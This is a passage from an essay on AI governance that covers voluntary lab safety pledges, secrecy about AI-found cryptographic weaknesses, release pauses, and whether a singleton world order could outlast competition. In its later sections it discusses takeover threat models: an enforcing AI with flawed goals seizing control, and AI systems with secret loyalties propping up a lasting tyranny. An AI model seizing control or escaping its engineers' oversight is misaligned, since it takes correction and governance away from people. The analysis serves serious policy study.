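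The most formal agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. In December the companies agreed that, by the end of the year, each would form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They also set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for those controls.

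According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The companies already have good reason to want this, because a model that accesses other people's computers without permission embarrasses its maker and drives away customers.

Hiring an auditor costs a company of this size almost nothing. An auditor who could delay a release would cost it much more, but the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The signatories did not agree to slow down, and no Chinese developers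 signed.

The Accord therefore hardly counts against the fourth premise, but it could make later agreements or laws easier to achieve. Rivals keep agreements more easily when they can notice violations, and a company that has worked with outside auditors for a year has less reason to fear a treaty or law that requires them. Whether this happens depends on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish, and METR's experience with redactions suggests that companies will defend their secrets firmly.

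### Keeping a discovery secret

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They say they told the American government, restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, and plan to move their own systems to newer, unaffected standards by mid-2027.

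This is a better example of restraint than the Accord, because a company that explained how its AI had broken widely used cryptography would win a great deal of scientific prestige. Only months earlier, in July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had explained new attacks on a digital signature scheme and on a reduced version of a common cipher. Those attacks didn't affect any system in use, whereas the later ones concern cryptography that people rely on, so the companies appear to have decided how much to publish based on the danger.

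Still, neither company gave up much. Each kept its discovery, avoided blame for any attacks that might have followed, and denied other competitors a useful method. The restraint also covers only publication, not the research itself. The companies argue that slowing such research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which is the usual argument for staying in a race.

The circumstances of the discovery support them on that point. If two companies found weaknesses independently within months, others may soon do the same. Suppose five other groups each have a 5% chance per month of finding the same thing. The chance that none of them has found it after six months is only about 21%. Secrecy of this kind gives defenders time to replace what is broken, but it would be much less useful if no replacement were ready.

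### A pause in releases

A company's decisions about its products are the most likely to hurt its business. In September 2026, OpenAI found that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity and decided to limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the decision came while OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, when they would want to show investors fast growth. OpenAI still planned to release the rest of the model widely, so it gave up part of a market, probably for a limited time.

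Anthropic went further at the end of November. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up with development. Less than a year earlier, the company had withdrawn its promise to stop alone. That change allowed it to keep racing but did not oblige it to, and it chose to hold back alone, at least in part.

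It is harder to judge how much the pause hurts Anthropic. The company loses sales that could have paid for computing power, and some customers may switch to a rival with newer models. But a pause in general release doesn't by itself stop a company from training models or using them in its own research. If METR is right that AI now causes most of the acceleration, a developer could keep much of its advantage without releasing its newest models. Holding them back would also keep them away from anyone who wanted to distil them.

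Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he also asks for laws to bind everyone. He argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists Amodei's principles for legislation, which include outside testing, evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

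A company caught in a multipolar trap would ask for this kind of law, since it could be careful without falling behind if its rivals had to be careful too. A company that was ahead might also ask for it, because slowing everyone down makes it harder for others to overtake. We can't tell from the request alone which motive a company has. An American law also would not bind developers in China.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to publish a policy on the speed of its research as well as its releases. Limiting research would be a much larger sacrifice than delaying a product, because it would slow the work that gives a developer its lead. So far no leading developer has accepted such a limit while its rivals remained free to continue.

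## Would a single world order last, and at what price?

A law that binds only American developers leaves developers elsewhere free to race. Bostrom and Alexander think only a singleton could close such gaps permanently, because any country that restrains itself alone eventually falls behind. But a singleton would be a solution only if it lasted and if life under it were better than life under the competition it ended.

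A single world order might have to last a very long time. Assadi points out that a world government could rule for a million years before dissolving into competing states and still have governed for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth has left to support life. If the risk of collapse is the same every year, it must be below about one in 1.4 million for the government to have an even chance of lasting a million years. At an annual risk of one in a thousand, it has an even chance of lasting only about 700 years.

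### Why Kaczynski expects a unified world to break up

Kaczynski supposes, for the sake of argument, that one global power has defeated the rest, or that several have agreed to give up every destructive form of competition. He thinks the peace would fail anyway, for three reasons:

1. The world would still be complex and tightly linked, so a breakdown in one place could quickly spread to the rest.
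2. Factions inside the ruling power would turn on one another, because they had put their quarrels aside only while an outside enemy threatened them all.
3. New competitors would keep arising, and selection would favour those best at escaping notice, or at surviving once the authorities had noticed them.

Kaczynski quotes Benjamin Franklin's observation that once a party has won its general aim, each member pursues his own interest and the party splits. He thinks intelligent machines would do the same, as long as they could tell whether an outside threat existed.

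He expects the new competitors to appear all along, so the peace would probably never arrive. His examples include drug cartels, hackers, and corporations that grow legally. A government's own army can also become a competitor, by staging a coup or controlling the government from behind the scenes. He doubts that anyone could design a world order that avoids this, just as he doubts long-range planning in general.

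### What AI could preserve

A world government that relied on human officials would be vulnerable to their changing their minds and taking bribes, and perhaps to their deaths. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do almost all human work, would make it feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many different values perfectly. It would also make it feasible to build institutions that would competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The paper claims that this is possible, not that it is likely. Most of the world's economic and military powers would first have to agree to set up such an institution and give it the means to defend itself.

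Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-run effects of AI, had earlier relied on a similar idea. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he lists it among the weakest parts of his case and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". The idea had no detailed technical report to support it, only some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and lock-in* partly fills that gap.

Preserving the values is the easier half of the task. Suppose fifteen computers each hold a copy of the founding rules, and each copy has a 1% chance per year of developing a particular error. Once a year the computers compare copies and restore the majority version. The error spreads to every copy only if at least eight develop it in the same year, which has a chance of less than one in a trillion. This assumes that the copies fail independently. A design flaw, or an attack that works on every computer, could change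 all fifteen at once.

An order that spread through space would also have to control distant settlers. Bostrom proposes giving every coloniser a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws. One of those laws would require all the coloniser's descendants to share the desire. Another would require stricter checks as technology improved, so that the chance of producing a rebel approached zero. The singleton could delay widespread settlement of space until it knew how to do this.

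Rebel colonies can keep appearing even if the risk that each new colony is disloyal approaches zero. Suppose that risk starts at 1% and halves with each generation. Any one line of descent then has about a 98% chance of staying loyal for ever. But if every colony founds two more, the number of new colonies doubles as fast as the risk halves, and a rebel colony appears about once every 50 generations. For the order to last, either the checks have to improve faster than the colonies multiply, or loyal neighbours have to be able to contain the occasional rebel. Limited space would eventually slow the doubling, so Bostrom's proposal may still work.

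### Do these answers meet Kaczynski's reasons?

These proposals do least to address the complexity of the world. An institution can preserve its goals perfectly and still fail to stop an epidemic or a collapse of the power supply. But a singleton could adopt protections that competitors can't. In Kaczynski's theory, groups neglect to prepare for a breakdown because preparing puts them behind their rivals. A power without rivals could keep large reserves, let regions run independently, and store backups of itself far apart. It would be most vulnerable where everything depended on the same software.

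AI would help a single world order most by reducing conflict between factions. Generals and ministers quarrel because they want different things, but a thousand copies of one AI with the same goal would have little to quarrel about. Kaczynski answers that selection produces factions among machines too. But selection needs variation, and regularly comparing the copies removes it. Human factions would still exist, but they would have no army to take over.

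Even without AI, history is less one-sided than he suggests. The Tokugawa government kept Japan almost free of civil war for more than two centuries, even though it faced little threat from abroad. It made regional lords spend much of their time in the capital and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. Two centuries is a long time for a human government, but far short of a million years.

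Whether new competitors could overthrow the order depends on how well it can detect them. Suppose a thousand hostile groups form every year. Each starts with a millionth of the world's power, doubles that share every year, and becomes too strong to stop once it has 1%. A group would have to stay hidden for about 13 years to reach that point.

| Chance of noticing a group each year | Chance that one group stays hidden for 13 years | How often a group gets through |
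| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1 in 100 | Ten times a year |
| 70% | 1 in 6 million | Once in about 6,000 years |
| 90% | 1 in 10 trillion | Once in 10 billion years |

Kaczynski's account leaves out the enormous difference that a modest improvement in detection makes. He could reply that the groups that escape detection will be the stealthiest, so the chance of noticing them falls over time. That is plausible, but growing groups also become harder to hide because they need more people, money and machines.

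Some groups would not need to grow to be dangerous. In a footnote, Kaczynski worries about amateurs who alter microbes, and notes that a large number of tiny risks can add up to a substantial one. If 10,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of starting a catastrophe, the total risk is about 1% a year, or 63% over a century. To prevent this, an authority would have to watch individuals as well as organisations, which makes maintaining stability much more intrusive.

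The answers about factions and coups also assume that engineers can give an AI goals and know they have succeeded. Friendly AI depends on the same ability. Without it, the AI that enforces the law may take over, like the subordinate army in Kaczynski's argument, and it has no need to hide because it already holds the weapons. Error correction would then preserve the engineers' mistake, since fourteen flawed copies would outvote a single correct one.

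So a singleton can't permanently substitute for solving the technical problem of Friendly AI, though it might do so temporarily. A human-run order with a 1% risk of collapse each year has about a 74% chance of lasting 30 years, which could be long enough to do the technical work without a race.

### The price of having no rivals

A bad singleton could last forever. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, considers a global totalitarian state the worst case for human freedom. Its rulers would never see a freer society doing better, and they could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help them stay in power. Caplan notes that a ruler can follow the rule "Avoid all change" more easily than a rule against only the changes that threaten the regime.

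Past tyrannies have often ended because foreigners defeated them, because the dictator died, or because soldiers refused to shoot. A world state would have no foreigners to defeat it. If AI did the policing and kept enforcing the founder's wishes after his death, the regime would not end in the other two ways either. *Here Are The Pathways* lists several ways AI could help someone set up such a regime, including systems with secret loyalties, better surveillance, and AI successfully aligned to bad values. The case for stability requires making AI obedient, but success at that increases the danger of a lasting tyranny.

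A well-meaning world government could still decay. In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021), Hanson notes that biospheres and competitive industries tend to keep innovating, while many individual systems get worse with age. Programmers add features to a large program until every part depends on every other. The program then becomes too hard to change, and someone has to write a replacement from scratch. Legal codes become tangled similarly, though rulers occasionally simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones, and industries with only a few firms innovate less. Hanson later added a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, who found that premodern states became more likely to fall as they aged, at least over about their first two centuries.

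These comparisons are suggestive, but the states in that study mostly had neighbours or rivals ready to exploit any weakness. Without them, a decaying world government might survive for a long time. Its decay may therefore threaten the people who live under it more than its own survival. Competition improves an industry partly by letting bad firms fail and better ones replace them, but a world government would have no competitor to replace it.

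Hanson has since come to worry about the opposite case, a world government that works too well. He has long promoted "futarchy", in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he imagines a world futarchy whose goal is to last as long as possible while keeping its residents happy. This government might be very good at preventing rivals while its population shrank comfortably towards extinction. The same system with a better long-term goal might take humanity to the stars.

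Hanson makes a related point about competent governments in *Dangers of Competent Governance*. They can keep a society running with less competition, so those with bad goals would decline faster and those with good goals would improve faster. He thinks this variety would be useful in the long run, after a possibly painful transition. But this requires many governments, with better ones able to replace worse ones. A single world government would have only one set of goals and no others to compare it with.

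### New minds and old mistakes

To keep out minds with power-maximising values, a singleton would have to decide which minds anyone may create, and stop the others before they did any harm. Carlsmith compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. The comparison is disturbing because some of the forbidden minds might have been harmless, or better than their judges. It would also be hard to define which minds count as power-maximising, since almost any capable agent wants some power to pursue its other goals.

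In his essay on Alexander's Gardener, Carlsmith notices that some people who fear AI would seize control of everything for its own purposes want someone with good values to do the same. They object mainly to the AI's values. But every group trusts its own values most, so each can use this reasoning to justify taking over. Carlsmith thinks people have good reasons to distrust anyone who seeks that much power, even for a good cause, and that traditions such as pluralism and checks and balances reflect hard lessons about such power.

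Even a careful and decent group could choose wrongly. Most powerful governments in 1700 tolerated slavery, and many profited from it. If they could have built machines to enforce their laws for a million years, slavery might still be legal. People today have no good reason to think they are the first to avoid a comparable mistake.

The obvious remedy is to preserve a procedure for changing the rules instead of the rules themselves. But a procedure that allows wise corrections may also allow harmful drift, and factions would fight over the procedure. A singleton could require changes to be slow, broadly supported and reversible. These requirements would hinder wise and harmful changes alike, so the founders would have to decide whether to guard more against their own errors or their successors'.

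### Too much control or too little

Carlsmith treats these dangers as one side of a trade-off. Too little control leaves people exposed to competition and dangerous technology, and too much brings tyranny, incompetence or uniformity. He also warns against comparing unrestrained competition with an ideal version of central control, which people may not get.

How much risk of tyranny is worth taking to create a singleton depends heavily on how good the alternative, unrestrained competition, would be. Suppose a good singleton is worth 1, a tyranny 0 and competition 0.5. Creating a singleton is then worthwhile only if the chance of tyranny is below 50%. If a tyranny would be as bad as a good singleton would be good, and so worth −1, the chance has to be below 25%. Greenblatt's estimate that power-maximising rivals would destroy about a fifth of the future's value implies that competition is worth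 about 0.8. The chance of tyranny then has to be below 20% if tyranny is worth 0, and below 10% if it is worth −1.

Nobody can measure these values, but the comparison helps explain why Alexander can accept a large risk of a ruler like Stalin, while Hanson finds even a small risk of permanent misrule hard to justify. Alexander expects competition to destroy nearly everything of value.

### Forbidding only a few things

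The choice looks less stark if the singleton does very little. Bostrom says it could be minimal and hardly disturb its inhabitants' lives. It would not have to ban experiments in advance, because it could step in later if one threatened its constitution. It might, for example, prohibit engineered plagues, unlimited copying of minds, and AIs built to seize power, and leave everything else to countries, firms and individuals.

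A short list of prohibitions leaves less room for moral error than a complete plan for society. Different communities could still live by different values, copy one another's successes and avoid one another's failures, which would preserve much of the competition Hanson favors. Hanson asks whether global systems would escape rot if people kept them simple and modular, with few interdependent parts, but he doesn't claim to know.

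Carlsmith readily accepts some restrictions, such as a legal ban on building biological weapons in basements. He thinks that if the same reasoning applies to AI, people should follow it there too. This approach is sensible because it considers one danger at a time and does not require a general preference for order or freedom.

But a power that enforces few rules can still be strong. Yudkowsky once gave destroying all the world's advanced AI chips as a rough example of how powerful an act might have to be to stop everyone else from building a deadly AI, though he said he did not advocate it. Carlsmith asks what else someone with that much power could do. An authority strong enough to enforce one rule on every army in the world could probably enforce many more, and its subjects would have to trust it not to do so.

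How intrusive a singleton would be depends as much on the kind of danger it prohibits as on the number of its rules. A singleton that prohibited only very large AI projects could look for huge data centres without entering anyone's home, but one that prohibited only plagues might have to monitor every laboratory and many private purchases to stop amateurs from making one.

Existing institutions show how far the world is from either. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries use civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it thinks are violating the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it can't use force. Assadi says that if global bodies can ever enforce their decisions directly, they will be a world government. He suggests that encouraging coordination among many powers may be more promising.

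One compromise is to divide enforcement among several powers. Each could keep its own inspectors and weapons, and all would have to approve any new prohibition. A would-be tyrant would need to capture all of them, but any one could block an urgent rule. If each of five powers independently approved 90% of good proposals, only 59% would pass. An AI that could enforce only one narrow rule would avoid this problem, provided that engineers could build it reliably and that nobody later discovered the rule was wrong.

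### Rivals from other stars

A singleton on Earth, or even across a thousand galaxies, would be only a local power if other civilisations existed. Assadi credits Finnveden with the point that the same problem would recur whenever civilisations from different planets met. A peaceful civilisation might then lose to one that had never restrained its own competitors. Tokugawa Japan faced a similar problem in 1853, when American warships arrived to demand that it open its ports, and its government fell 15 years later.

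Someone raised this objection after Carlsmith's talk on whether goodness can compete. Carlsmith accepted that a civilisation that met fully grown power-maximisers would lose or get caught in a wasteful arms race, but he doubts that such a meeting will happen. He thinks the most natural explanation for why we see no aliens is that life is extremely rare and the universe extremely large, and he would not be surprised if nobody else were close enough ever to reach us. Hanson, who has modelled how alien civilisations might spread, thinks that if humanity expands through space, it can expect to meet others in roughly a billion years.

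A singleton could also limit competition among its own members and still invest heavily in weapons and research to defend itself. If defence is much easier than attack over long distances, it might not need to match a rival's strength. Its preparations would use resources, perhaps for billions of years, and might prove unnecessary if no rival ever came. But unrestrained competition at home is a poor way to prepare for aliens, because it could destroy what people value long before any arrived.
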